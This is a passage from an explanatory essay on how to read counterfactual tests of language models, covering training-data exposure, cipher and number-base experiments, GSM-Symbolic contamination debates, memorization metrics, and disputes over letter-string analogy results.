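In the test with the added demand, accuracy is likely to drop whether or not the model has a general procedure, so a drop is very weak evidence that it lacks one. This is true even if the demand didn't cause this particular drop, because the demand would often cause one.

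The starting estimate also matters. Someone who initially gave only a 20% chance that the model lacked a general procedure would raise it to 54% after the cleaner test, or to 25% after the other.

Several weak tests can together provide strong evidence, and Wu and colleagues cite the consistent gap across tasks with different prompts. If eleven independent tests of one ability each had the weaker figures in the table, eleven drops would raise belief from 50% to about 97%. But the tests wouldn't be independent if one cause, such as too little room to work, lowered all eleven scores. The tasks also involve different abilities, and a model could have a general procedure for addition but none for chess.

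### Can hidden competence excuse every failure?

A critic could reply that this view makes competence untestable. Whenever a model fails, its defenders can blame the prompt, and if a better prompt doesn't help, they can blame the notation or the time limit. Wu and colleagues concede that a more carefully designed prompt might close the gap, and that nobody could feasibly rule this out.

This is a good objection to excuses that can't be tested separately. An excuse deserves weight when it implies a separate prediction that could turn out to be false. For example, if letter digits caused the failures in base 11, accuracy should rise when more familiar symbols replace them.

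Duhem reports a similar rule from the physiologist Claude Bernard. Suppose a physiologist believes that a certain nerve root controls movement in part of the body, cuts it, and still sees that part move. The physiologist may attribute the movement to a secondary cause only if a special experiment has given evidence of that cause.

An auxiliary demand weakens the evidence that a drop in accuracy provides, but a follow-up test without the demand can restore most of its strength. In the example above, a model with a general procedure had a 0.7 chance of showing a drop. Suppose this consists of a 0.2 chance of a drop that would remain without the demand and a 0.5 chance of one that would disappear. For a model without a general procedure, suppose these chances are 0.90 and 0.05. If researchers remove the demand and the drop remains, the probability that the model has no general procedure rises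 from 58% to 82%. If the drop disappears, the probability falls to 9%.

Psychologists have long used this kind of check. Firestone (2020) argues in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* that a fair comparison between two kinds of mind or machine must allow for the different constraints on each. Babies drop their toys as if they didn't know that things fall. Perhaps they know but have poor control of their hands. If so, they should show the knowledge in a test that doesn't involve their hands, and they do look longer at an object that floats without support than at one that rests on a surface.

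Firestone gives a similar example with machines. Some image-recognition programs confidently label meaningless patterns as familiar things, such as a crossword puzzle. These programs can only choose from a fixed list of labels, so they can't answer that a picture shows nothing in particular. When Zhou and Firestone gave people the same restriction, the people's choices agreed with a program's more often than chance would predict.

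In other cases, a failure persists after researchers allow for a constraint that might have explained it. Chimpanzees that grow up around people don't learn to speak, possibly because their vocal tracts can't produce the sounds. Researchers therefore taught sign language to a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky, who learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the grammar. Firestone considers this better evidence that chimpanzees lack the competence for language than their failure to speak, because signing doesn't depend on the vocal tract.

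Firestone draws the same conclusion about nine image-recognition networks that Kim and colleagues trained on simple shapes. The networks learned to tell whether two shapes were touching, but stayed at or near chance at telling whether two shapes were the same. People find the second task easy, so limits on human performance couldn't explain the difference. Kim and colleagues also ruled out poor visual sharpness as the cause.

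Those who think that a model merely recites have to meet the same standard. Grzankowski and colleagues complain that explanations such as "it is only predicting the next token" fit anything a model might write, and that people apply them after the fact without predicting what the model will get right or wrong. Wu and colleagues' account is better because it yields a prediction that can be tested. If the models depend on what is common in their training data, they should do better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11, and they mostly did.

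### What each explanation predicts

Several causes can contribute to the same drop in accuracy, and some lead to similar errors. For example, a default-specific procedure and interference can both produce answers that would be right under the default rules. Researchers therefore usually need more than one result to tell the causes apart.

| Possible cause of the drop | Pattern it predicts |
|---|---|
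| The model has only a default-specific procedure | It handles new default questions well. The gap remains when the altered rule is clear, the notation is familiar and the model has ample room to work. |
| The model recalls stored answers | Accuracy also falls on default questions that were absent from training. |
| The altered version is harder | A default task with the same number and kind of steps shows a similar drop. |
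| The model misunderstood the condition | It fails the comprehension check, and a clearer description raises its scores on both the check and the task. |
| The altered version has an extra auxiliary demand | Removing the demand shrinks the gap, and adding it to the default task lowers accuracy there too. |
| The model runs into a computational limit | The gap widens as problems get longer and narrows when the model can write out more steps. |
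| Stored knowledge interferes with a general procedure | Intermediate steps are often correct even when the final answer follows the default rule. The gap shrinks when the problem looks less like the familiar version. |

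## Can exposure to training data explain the pattern?

Exposure is how often a task, its answers or its method appeared in a model's training data. Exposure to the default task can distort a counterfactual test by raising the default score, which widens the gap between the default and counterfactual scores. Exposure to the altered task can also raise the counterfactual score and hide a gap.

In the extreme case, the training data include the test questions. Nwadike and colleagues distinguish this from training on similar questions. They suggest that a model trained on three school maths problems may have to reason through a fourth, whereas a model trained on 10,000 may solve the next one by following a familiar pattern. They call both cases contamination, although the second can occur without any test questions in the training data.

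Hidden exposure to the altered version is harder to notice because it makes a model look better. Suppose a model has one routine for adding in base 10 and two others, learned from programming texts, for bases 8 and 16. It would show almost no gap between base 10 and those two bases but still fail in base 7. As Wu and colleagues acknowledge, the web probably contains code that draws rotated versions of some objects in their drawing task, so the gap might be larger under conditions a model has never seen.

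### Common conditions and nearby ones

Wu and colleagues chose their number bases partly to study the effect of exposure. Bases 9 and 11 are closer to base 10, but bases 8 and 16 are more common. Two other tasks allow a similar comparison. Drop-D guitar tuning lowers the lowest string by two semitones. Raising that string by one semitone is a smaller change but much less common. In the room task, swapping north and south flips one axis of the map, just as swapping east and west does, but the north–south swap may have been more familiar because some graphics libraries have a vertical axis that runs downwards.

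GPT-4 did better in the more common condition each time:

| More common condition | Less common condition | Direct answers, common vs less common (%) | Step by step, common vs less common (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base 8 | Base 9 | 82.3 vs 23.4 | 60.2 vs 38.6 |
| Base 16 | Base 11 | 63.0 vs 38.4 | 74.0 vs 56.5 |
| Lowest string down two semitones | Lowest string up one semitone | 22.5 vs 11.7 | 25.8 vs 12.5 |
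| North and south swapped | East and west swapped | 57 vs 29 | 71 vs 23 |

The result for addition is fairly consistent across models. In seven of the eight combinations of four models and two prompts, the model scored higher in both common bases than in either rare one.

Memorized sums are unlikely to explain the base-16 scores. Base 16 has 240 two-digit numbers, so a complete table of their sums would have 57,600 entries. The table for base 9 would have only 5,184, yet GPT-4 did better in base 16. If exposure is the cause, GPT-4 more plausibly learned the method from examples than memorized individual sums.

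But how common a condition is doesn't explain every result. Claude 1.3 did worse with north and south swapped (51% when answering directly) than with east and west swapped (72%). GPT-4's advantage in base 16 over base 9 reversed on four-digit sums, and also on two-digit sums with two worked examples (57.8% in base 16, 67.0% in base 9). When GPT-4 worked step by step, it got only two more chords right out of 120 with drop-D tuning than with the second-lowest string raised by two semitones.

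Nor did Wu and colleagues count how often each condition appears in text. They relied on general knowledge of what programmers and guitarists do.

### Twenty-five versions of one cipher

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) counted how often some tasks appear in text. They argued that a model trained to predict text should do better on common tasks than on rare ones that are no more complex. One of their tests used shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. To decode a message, the reader moves every letter back by the same number. There are 25 possible shifts, and one simple procedure works for all of them.

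OpenAI had not published the training data of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, so the researchers counted shift ciphers in C4, a large public collection of web text. Shifts of 1, 3 and 13 were the most common. A shift of 1 is the obvious textbook example, Julius Caesar used 3, and internet forums use 13 to hide text such as spoilers. The researchers then told each model which shift to use, showed it an example and asked it to decode 100 ordinary English sentences.

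GPT-4 decoded 82% of the sentences with a shift of 1 and 76% with a shift of 3, but only 2% with a shift of 2. It decoded at least half with a shift of 13 and less than 3% with each of the 22 rarer shifts. GPT-3.5 decoded 21% with a shift of 13 and none with any other shift. The amount of counting can't explain these results, because a shift of 2 needs less counting than a shift of 3.

GPT-4's performance did not match frequency perfectly. A shift of 13 was by far the most common in C4, but GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3. McCoy and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's training data may have contained a different mix of documents from C4.

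Their Pig Latin test compared smaller differences in frequency. Pig Latin moves the opening consonants of a word to the end and adds "ay", so "frogs" becomes "ogsfray". Speakers disagree about what to add to words that start with a vowel. In the Pile, another public collection of text, the researchers found 68 descriptions that add "way" to such words, 46 that add "ay", 26 that add "yay" and 8 that add "hay". GPT-4's accuracy rose with the frequency of the variant, from 23% to 42%.

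The probability of the correct answer mattered too, even when the task stayed the same. GPT-4 reversed a list of words correctly 97% of the time when the result was a likely English sentence, and 53% of the time when it was an unlikely string of words. McCoy and colleagues explain this as a tendency to produce probable text when the model is uncertain of the answer. Comparing accuracy on two tasks can therefore be misleading if one has more predictable answers.

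### What changed with a reasoning model

These results describe models from 2023. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) repeated some of the tests on o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. o1-preview did about equally well on the common and rare versions of five tasks, including ciphers with shifts of 13 (common) and 12 (rare). Each of the five older models in the comparison had done much better on the common versions of at least some of these tasks.

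Some of this equality arose because the questions were easy. On the acronym task, o1-preview scored 100% for joining the first letters of a list of words and 99.9% for joining the second letters, both too close to the maximum to reveal a difference. The researchers therefore made two tasks harder. When every word in a list began with *i*, the model sorted the list into alphabetical order more accurately than into reverse order. When the hidden message was an unlikely sentence, it did better with a shift of 13 than with a shift of 12. Across the cipher questions, its accuracy ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable.

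The model also used far more tokens in its chain of thought for the rare cipher and the rare acronyms, though not for the rare versions of the other three tasks. A model that can do extra work can therefore be equally accurate on two versions of a task even when one is harder. A counterfactual test of a reasoning model should measure the length of the chain of thought as well as accuracy.

### New numbers in old questions

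A model could have memorised a public test and still have no trouble with new rules. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) looked for memorisation by changing the names and numbers in school maths problems. They turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular public test, into templates and generated 50 variants from each. The rules stay the same, so this is a test for recall and not a counterfactual test.

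For 21 of the 25 models that Mirzadeh and colleagues tested, accuracy on the original questions was towards the high end of the range for the variants. They named contamination as a possible explanation. They also hypothesised more broadly that the models copied reasoning steps from their training data and were not capable of genuine logical reasoning.

Part of the drop could be chance. If a model can solve 80% of such problems, its score on 100 of them will typically vary by about four points, because √(100 × 0.8 × 0.2) = 4. The ICLR blog post *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* applied standard statistical tests to the published scores. Only three of the 25 models did significantly worse on the variants (by more than chance would usually produce), and one did significantly better. The evidence was somewhat stronger across models. For the largest model from each of the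 seven families, taken together, a difference this consistent would arise by chance about 5% of the time.

The variants also had larger numbers. One original question involved 62 toys, but its template drew the total from between 100 and 500. The ICLR Blogposts analysis estimated that the larger numbers in this template would lower the chance that Phi-3.5-mini, a small model from Microsoft, got all the arithmetic right from 86.6% to 82.1%. That 4.5-point drop compares with the model's 5.9-point drop on the whole test. For Llama 3 8B, the estimated effect was less than one point.

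Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran 20 of the original models and compared each question with its own variants. This method is more sensitive because it accounts for some questions being harder than others. They found a statistically significant change in accuracy for eight models, when chance alone would produce about one. The numbers in the variants were larger overall than in the original questions. When they accounted for this, the change was no longer significant in four of the eight models.

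For two models, Gemma-2-9B and Mathstral-7B, they found no explanation for the drop except patterns learned from training data. This is an argument by elimination, and they acknowledge that the models may instead have been very sensitive to format, since the drop disappeared when they reworded the worked examples in the prompt.

GSM-Symbolic is therefore weaker evidence of contamination than its original conclusion suggested. But a model whose score doesn't drop on the variants may still have scored well because of exposure to similar problems. Training on thousands of school maths problems would raise its scores on both the originals and the variants, so comparing the two would not reveal the effect.

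Mirzadeh and colleagues also added a clause to each problem that looked relevant but did not affect the answer. Accuracy fell by as much as 65%, and the ICLR Blogposts analysis found a significant drop for every model. In the best-known case, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 94.9% to 63.0%.

In March 2026, *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* repeated this test with GPT-4o and two newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple, where most of the original researchers worked, had not released the questions, so the replication used 945 new ones written with Claude's help. The drops were initially similar to those in the original test, but many of the added clauses were ambiguous. In one, some bags "used to contain" a different weight, which a reader might take as a hint to use that weight. GPT-5.5 classified the added clause as clearly irrelevant in only 117 questions. On those, the three models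 lost between 0 and 2 points, too little to distinguish from zero.

The test used the version of GPT-4o that was current in 2024, so the model's recovery came from clearer questions, not progress in AI. The filter was itself a language model, so it might have kept the clauses that language models most easily ignore. The sample of 117 questions is also too small to rule out a small drop.

### Does better performance on common tasks mean recitation?

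Wu and colleagues describe the advantage of common conditions as "a memorization-like effect". A link between a condition's frequency in the training data and the model's accuracy shows that training on a task matters, but it doesn't show what the model learned, because a general procedure would also have to be learned from training. A model that had seen more examples of addition in different bases might have a better general procedure, or it might have more procedures that each work in only one base.

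Practice can also make parts of a general procedure more reliable. People recite the alphabet forwards more easily than backwards, and many would be slower and less accurate at putting a list into reverse alphabetical order, even though they understand what reverse order is. They may even use the same method to sort in either direction, with one well-practised part that helps more in one direction than the other.

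A small difference in accuracy on each letter can produce a large difference in accuracy on whole sentences. Suppose a model decodes a sentence of 40 letters one letter at a time, and the answer counts only if every letter is right. The model would need to get about 99.5% of letters right to decode 82% of sentences, as GPT-4 did with a shift of 1, and about 91% of letters right to decode 2% of sentences, as it did with a shift of 2. So a model could apply the same procedure to both ciphers and still produce a gap of 80 percentage points.

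On this reading, with 91% accuracy per letter, a typical wrong answer would have three or four wrong letters and still resemble the original. The failures that McCoy and colleagues printed look very different. With a shift of 12, GPT-4 decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet". Occasional errors in decoding single letters wouldn't produce that sentence. GPT-4 seems to have written something plausible while making little use of the encoded text. A few printed examples can't establish how common such errors were, but they favour the view that GPT-4 had no usable procedure for that shift, at least when prompted as the researchers prompted it.

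In base-9 addition, by contrast, worked examples closed most of GPT-4's gap, so limited exposure in training may have left it with a procedure that was unreliable or hard to trigger. The same correlation between accuracy and frequency in training data can have different causes in different tasks.

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, gave small reasoning models the same 250 school maths problems in 11 languages. They cut off each chain of thought at different points and made the model answer immediately. The largest model (32 billion parameters) had an accuracy, averaged over the cut-off points, of 0.75 in English but 0.38 in Swahili, which is much rarer in training data. Yet the way the correct answer emerged inside the model looked broadly similar across languages, especially the common ones. If that is right, less exposure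 to a language can reduce accuracy without making the model solve the problem in a different way. Poorer understanding of the Swahili questions could also explain part of the accuracy gap.

### How to tell the explanations apart

Researchers could start with models whose training data are public and count how often base-9 addition appears, instead of guessing from C4 or from the habits of programmers. They could also check whether the training text contains particular sums, explanations of the method, or both.

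Counting can't show which documents affected an answer. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), Laura Ruis and colleagues tried to estimate this by calculating how strongly each of five million sampled training documents had influenced two models' answers. For factual questions, the most influential documents often contained the answer. For maths problems they usually didn't, but many showed how to solve a similar problem, for example with a formula or code. This is evidence against simple recall, but it doesn't show how general the learned procedure was. A document that explains column addition in base 10 could help a model learn either "carry at ten" or "carry at the base".

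A model can also reproduce a training text without having memorised it, because the text was predictable anyway. Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, give the example of a model that continues "The murder was committed by" with "John Doe". The name is a common placeholder, so the model might write it without having seen that sentence. Their measure compares two probabilities:

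- *P*(*s* | *p*), the probability that the model writes the continuation *s* after the opening *p*
- *P*(*s*), the average probability that it writes *s* after openings drawn at random from the training data

They count a text as memorised only if *P*(*s* | *p*) is both high and many times larger than *P*(*s*). For the largest Llama and OPT models they tested, 55% to 90% of the sequences that earlier methods would have labelled as memorised failed this test.

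The measure works for phrases such as "John Doe", but it can't distinguish recall from calculation. A model that calculates 27 + 62 will give 89 a high probability after "27 + 62 =" and a low one after most other text, so its answer would look as memorised as one retrieved from a stored table.

Retraining the model without the item is a better test. If a model still answers 89 when its training data never included 27 + 62, it can't have recalled that sum. Tiwari and colleagues used this approach to check their own measure, which takes less computation. They trained a small model on Wikipedia text, then retrained it 50 times, each time with a different sequence removed. The drop in a sequence's probability after its removal had a correlation of 0.71 with their measure, where 1 would be a perfect correlation.

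Removing individual sums from the training data would still not show whether a model had learned a general procedure or one specific to the default condition. To test this, researchers would have to control exposure to whole conditions, such as number bases. They could train several copies of a model on the same base-10 sums, give each copy a different amount of practice in bases 8, 9 and 11, and test every copy in base 7, which none had seen.

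| Result | What it would favour |
|---|---|
| Removing particular sums lowers accuracy only on those sums | Recall |
| Practice in a base raises accuracy in that base but not in base 7 | A separate procedure for each base |
| Practice in several bases also raises accuracy in base 7 | A general procedure |
| Base 7 improves but remains less accurate than the practised bases | A general procedure with help from practice or stored knowledge |

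The experiment would need strict control of the training data, since a few pages about base 7 could spoil the result. It would also be expensive for large models. Tiwari and colleagues needed a new training run for each of their 50 sequences, and their model had only 124 million parameters. Outside researchers can neither inspect the training data of a closed model such as GPT-4 nor remove anything from it.

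## Could the failure lie in another skill the task needs?

Even a model with plenty of relevant training can fail a test because the task also demands a skill other than the one being tested. Researchers have long disputed whether this explains language models' failures on analogies between strings of letters. Both sides agree that GPT-3 and GPT-4 did badly once researchers scrambled the alphabet. Critics took this as evidence that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy, while defenders blamed the models' trouble with counting.

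### Analogies in a scrambled alphabet

If a b c d changes to a b c e, how should i j k l change? Most people answer i j k m, replacing the last letter with the next one in the alphabet. Someone who answers i j k e has followed a different rule, "replace the last letter with e", which also fits the example. In these studies, the "correct" answer is the one the researchers think reflects the more abstract rule.

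Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu gave such problems to GPT-3 and to 57 students for *Emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2023). There were six types:

- extend a sequence by one letter
- replace the last letter with its successor
- replace the first letter with its predecessor
- remove a repeated letter
- correct a letter that is out of sequence
- sort the letters

GPT-3 beat the students' average on most types of problem. It also did well on number puzzles that the researchers invented for the study, and they concluded that it had acquired a general ability to reason by analogy.

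Hodel and West (2024), in *Response*, first posted in 2023, objected that websites discuss letter-string problems, so GPT-3 might have learned from similar ones. They gave it a scrambled alphabet, shown here with the letters' positions:

| Positions | Letters |
|---|---|
| 1 to 9 | x y l k w b f z t |
| 10 to 18 | n j r q a h v g m |
| 19 to 26 | u o p d i c s e |

They also changed the step from one letter to two. In one problem, x y l k changes to x y l b, and the solver must change t n j r in the same way. In this alphabet, b is two places after k and a is two places after r, so the answer is t n j a.

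The 121 students who took this test did about as well as on the original problems. GPT-3's accuracy fell below 10% on four of the six types but stayed close to its level in the original study on the other two, removing a repeated letter and sorting. Hodel and West noticed that these are the only types in which the answer contains no new letter. They still attributed the pattern to training data, but a model that had trouble moving from letter to letter in a new alphabet would produce the same pattern.

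*Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning* (Lewis and Mitchell, 2024) varied the alphabet more systematically, by moving 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters or by replacing the letters with symbols. People were about equally accurate with every alphabet, but the models were less accurate with the scrambled alphabets and least accurate with symbols.

A longer paper, Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, added harder problems, for example with the second string in reverse order. These are the percentages correct, averaged over all the alphabets, including the ordinary one:

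| | Simplest problems | One complication | Three complications |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 75.4 | 35.8 | 26.0 |
| GPT-3 | 48.8 | 33.3 | 16.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 35.0 | 17.5 | 7.8 |
| GPT-4 | 45.2 | 27.1 | 19.5 |

People's lead over GPT-4 was 30 points on the simplest problems but less than 7 on the hardest, where nobody did well.

To check comprehension, Lewis and Mitchell asked the models which letter came after or before a given one. GPT-4 was almost perfect, even for pairs the scrambling had affected, where it named the successor correctly 100% of the time and the predecessor 97%. It evidently knew which letters were neighbours but still failed many of the analogies.

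### Does the task require counting?

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025) defended the models in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*. They argued that a solver must convert the letters of a scrambled alphabet into positions. This requires precise counting, which language models are known to do badly.

Suppose b f z t changes to b f z n. In Hodel and West's alphabet, b, f, z and t are the 6th to 9th letters and n is the 10th, so the last letter changes to the one that follows it. If the next string is p d i c, the 21st to 24th letters, its last letter should change to s, the 25th.

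To test this explanation, Webb and colleagues used a version of GPT-4 that could write and run computer code. It often used code for these problems without being told to. Its accuracy was not significantly different from people's, while plain GPT-4 got only 21.7% right. They also asked GPT-4 how far apart two letters were in the scrambled alphabet, for distances of up to two places in either direction. It was right 10.8% of the time.

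Lewis and Mitchell reply that a solver doesn't need to know that b is the sixth letter and p the twenty-first, only to see that n comes right after t and to find the letter right after c. They add that Mitchell and Douglas Hofstadter, who invented these problems, meant them to involve no arithmetic on letters.

The two sides checked different parts of the task. A solver must first recognise how the letters in the example are related and then apply that relation to a new letter. Lewis and Mitchell tested only whether GPT-4 could apply a relation, and it passed. GPT-4 failed when Webb and colleagues tested only whether it could recognise one, but they asked for a number, which a solver may not need. Neither side asked the simpler question of whether n comes right after t.

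There is also disagreement about what analogical reasoning includes. Webb and colleagues treat finding positions as a preparatory step that supplies the analogy's inputs. But if analogical reasoning means recognizing that two pairs of things are related in the same way, a model that can't identify how t and n are related has failed at part of that reasoning. More experiments won't settle this disagreement, because it depends on which ability the test is supposed to measure.

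### What changed when GPT-4 could run code?

Webb and colleagues' 2024 preprint describes the original experiment in detail. The two versions of GPT-4 differed in more than access to code:

| | Plain GPT-4 | GPT-4 with code |
|---|---|---|
| Written working | None: the prompt asked for the answer only | As much as the model chose to write |
| Temperature (how much chance affects each token) | 0 | 1 |
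| Number of problems | 600 | 120 |
| Scoring | Answers in a fixed format | By hand |

When the version with code declined to answer, the researchers ran it again until it gave an answer.

Most of these differences probably mattered little. The version with code solved 70 of its 120 problems, or 58%, with a margin of error of about 9 points, so the small sample can't explain its lead over plain GPT-4. A higher temperature adds randomness, which is more likely to lower accuracy than to raise it. Each problem had a definite expected answer, which left little room for generous hand scoring. The freedom to write out a chain of thought is a more serious problem, because it could have raised accuracy without any code.

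The published version adds two comparisons to address this. In one, GPT-4 wrote a chain of thought without using code. It did better than plain GPT-4 but significantly worse than both people and the version with code, so writing out its reasoning doesn't alone explain the improvement. In the other, the researchers told the version with code not to use it, and its accuracy was 22.5%, almost the same as plain GPT-4's. Hidden instructions in the code version are therefore unlikely to have caused the improvement.

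The second comparison is less useful for ruling out the effect of written working. A chain of thought helped plain GPT-4, but the version told not to use code did barely better than plain GPT-4, so it may not have written much working. The article's main text doesn't say whether all conditions used the same temperature and scoring. Plain GPT-4 and the version told not to use code were probably tested on the same number of problems, since their reported percentages and significance test fit 130 and 135 correct answers out of 600.

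The preprint's results for each type of problem show where code helped:

| Type of problem | GPT-4 with code, correct out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Successor | 19 |
| Remove a repeated letter | 18 |
| Predecessor | 16 |
| Extend the sequence | 11 |
| Sort | 6 |
| Correct a letter | 0 |

When extending sequences, GPT-4 failed nine of the ten problems with a step of two letters. In all nine, it assumed that the step was one letter and didn't use code to measure it. In the tenth, it measured the step with code and answered correctly. This is good evidence that finding positions was an obstacle, since the model and the type of problem were the same throughout.

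The errors in correcting and sorting are harder to blame on counting, because the model could look up any position it needed. But 16 of its 20 errors in correcting a letter, and 6 of its 14 errors in sorting, followed a different but valid rule. In one sorting problem, for example, x k l y w changes to x y l k w, and the solver must change h r q a j in the same way. Sorting the letters by the scrambled alphabet gives j r q a h, which the researchers counted as correct. Swapping the second and fourth letters also fits the example, but it gives h a q r j. People often make such errors too, so the test also requires guessing which rule the researchers had in mind.

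The model also used code for more than counting. In one problem, q a h v changes to q a h m, and the model had to change k w b f in the same way. It used code to look up the letters' positions, then worked out the rule itself, writing that the last letter moves forward two places. It used code again to apply the rule and build the answer, k w b t.

Looking up positions with code also turned a strange alphabet into ordinary numbers, which are a very familiar sequence. Webb and colleagues accept this, and reasonably argue that people also solve new problems by restating them in familiar terms, much as one might convert a base-9 sum to base 10. But the code removed both the need to count and the unfamiliar order, so a model whose procedure worked only on familiar sequences would also have improved.

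Researchers could separate the two by listing each letter's neighbours in the prompt, stating that w comes after k, b comes after w, and so on. The order would still be unfamiliar, but a model could solve the problems by following the list, without numbering anything. If plain GPT-4 did well with the list, locating letters was probably the obstacle, but if it still failed, counting would be a poor explanation.

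### Can counting explain the failures on number puzzles?

The number puzzles, called digit matrices, are grids with one missing entry. Here is a simple one:

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 4 | 5 | ? |

The answer is 6. Other puzzles repeat a digit, rearrange three digits from row to row, or combine the contents of two cells in a third. De Varda, Saponaro and Marelli (2025), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, repeated the original experiment with the open model Mixtral-8x7B and confirmed the reported effects on these puzzles.

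In the original puzzles, the missing entry was always at the bottom right. Lewis and Mitchell tried two changes: they replaced the digits with symbols, and they moved the gap to a random cell. These are the percentages correct:

| | Original | Symbols | Gap moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 71.5 | 70.4 | 77.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 81.3 | 79.0 | 48.0 |
| GPT-4 | 81.0 | 79.2 | 47.7 |

Replacing digits with symbols made almost no difference to the models' performance. The comparison is slightly uneven because the symbol version left out puzzles like the one above, which need a natural order to count through. Still, the models could recognise and continue many patterns in symbols.

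GPT-4's score fell 33 points when the gap was moved. Trouble with counting doesn't explain the drop well, because the puzzle has the same nine cells and the same rules wherever the gap is. GPT-4 also correctly named the gap's row and column in all nine positions of a simple test grid, while GPT-3.5 managed only six. This check was small and used an easy grid, but it gives no support to the idea that GPT-4 lost track of the gap.

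Another auxiliary demand may be responsible. When the gap is at the end, a model can answer by continuing the text, which its training prepares it to do. To fill an earlier gap, it has to use entries that come after the gap, and the prompt told GPT-4 to give only the answer, so it could not write out intermediate steps. Researchers could test this explanation by letting the model write out each row before answering. Until then it is only a possibility, and it differs from the explanation Webb and colleagues proposed for scrambled alphabets.

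The original study's story problems don't require counting either. The solver reads a story and decides which of two others has the same pattern of causes. Lewis and Mitchell found that GPT-4 chose correctly for all 18 stories when the right answer came first, but for only 13 when it came second. People scored 78% in both orders. If order made no difference, GPT-4's results on five stories would all change in the same direction about 6% of the time, so this alone is weak evidence that order matters. But GPT-4's accuracy also depended on the order in the original study, where it got 16 right in one order and 11 in the other.

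### Children, adults and unfamiliar symbols

Hodel and West point out that doing worse than people is not, by itself, evidence that a model can't reason by analogy. Adults would outscore children on these problems, but that wouldn't mean children lack the ability. The change in accuracy from one alphabet to another is more informative than who scores highest.

Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models generalize analogy solving like children can?*, tested 42 children aged 7 to 9, 62 adults and four models. Everyone solved the same five problems in the Latin alphabet, the Greek alphabet and an invented list of symbols. The percentages correct were:

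| | Latin | Greek | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88 | 91 | 89 |
| Children | 62 | 66 | 67 |
| Claude 3.5 | 68 | 62 | 46 |
| GPT-4o | 85 | 63 | 48 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 79 | 74 | 27 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 60 | 39 | 14 |

GPT-4o was 23 points more accurate than the children in the Latin alphabet but 19 points less accurate with symbols. The children's scores didn't fall. The models were at a disadvantage in one respect, because they could write at most ten tokens and so had no room to work through a problem before answering.

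Stevenson and colleagues also asked the models directly which symbol came one or two places before or after another. Llama did poorly on the symbol list in this check too, so trouble finding symbols could explain its failure on the analogies. Claude 3.5 did about equally well on the check in all three alphabets, yet its accuracy on the analogies fell by 22 points. Like GPT-4 in Lewis and Mitchell's study, it could find a neighbouring symbol when asked but often failed to use this ability in an analogy.

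In another check, Stevenson and colleagues gave the models analogies that each used a single rule. The models had no trouble with rules that only repeated symbols, even in the invented list. But all of them struggled with rules in that list that required the previous symbol or the one two places ahead. There were only five questions per rule, but the result agrees with what Hodel and West found for GPT-3. The models could apply a rule to unfamiliar symbols as long as it didn't depend on the symbols' order.

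### What has each side established?

The critics have shown that the models of 2022 to 2024 were much less robust than people on simple analogies. Several independent studies found this with different alphabets and models, and GPT-4's drop on the number puzzles shows that the weakness wasn't limited to alphabets. This is strong evidence against the claim that GPT-3 and GPT-4 had a general, human-like ability to solve new analogies from a simple prompt.

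The failure is weaker evidence that the models only imitated familiar problems. If they had, they should also have failed when symbols replaced digits or when they had to repeat an unfamiliar symbol.

Webb and colleagues have shown that GPT-4 could solve many of the scrambled problems once it had a way to look up positions. Despite its low scores, then, it could find and apply the rules, at least for most successor and predecessor problems. But they haven't shown that trouble with counting was the only cause of those scores. Code also made the sequence familiar, and trouble with counting doesn't explain the effect of moving the gap in a number puzzle or changing the order of two stories.

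### Do auxiliary demands affect some models more than others?

Babies may know more about falling objects than they can show with their clumsy hands. In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, Hu and Frank (2024) asked whether a task's extra demands also hide what less capable models can do. They tested 13 open models with between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters.

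The researchers tested models on the number puzzles in two ways. In the more demanding one, a model had to write the answer. In the other, the researchers checked whether the model gave the right answer the highest probability among a fixed set of possible answers. They also compared two ways of testing knowledge of grammar: asking a model which of two sentences was more grammatical or, more simply, checking which one it gave a higher probability.

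The more demanding method usually gave lower scores, and the difference tended to be larger for smaller models. The difference also shrank during the training of one model, OLMo 7B. But it stayed roughly flat across model sizes in the Pythia family, and its relationship with size was not statistically significant for trick questions with a tempting wrong answer.

Guessing could produce part of this pattern in the number puzzles. Hu and Frank measured the difference in log odds, ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)), between choosing an answer and writing one, where *p* is accuracy. Suppose a weak model picks at random from five answers and gets 20% right, but gets only 1% right when it has to write the answer. The difference in log odds is 3.2. For a strong model that gets 90% right when choosing and 85% when writing, it is about 0.5. The weak model therefore seems to have much more hidden ability than the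 strong one, although it was only guessing.

The other tests avoid this problem. The grammar test has two options under either method, so guessing gives 50% both times. In a test of predicting the last word of a passage, Hu and Frank measured the probability of the right word, so a model couldn't gain by guessing from a list. In both tests, the difference between the methods shrank as model size increased, although the grammar result was only just significant (*p* = 0.046).

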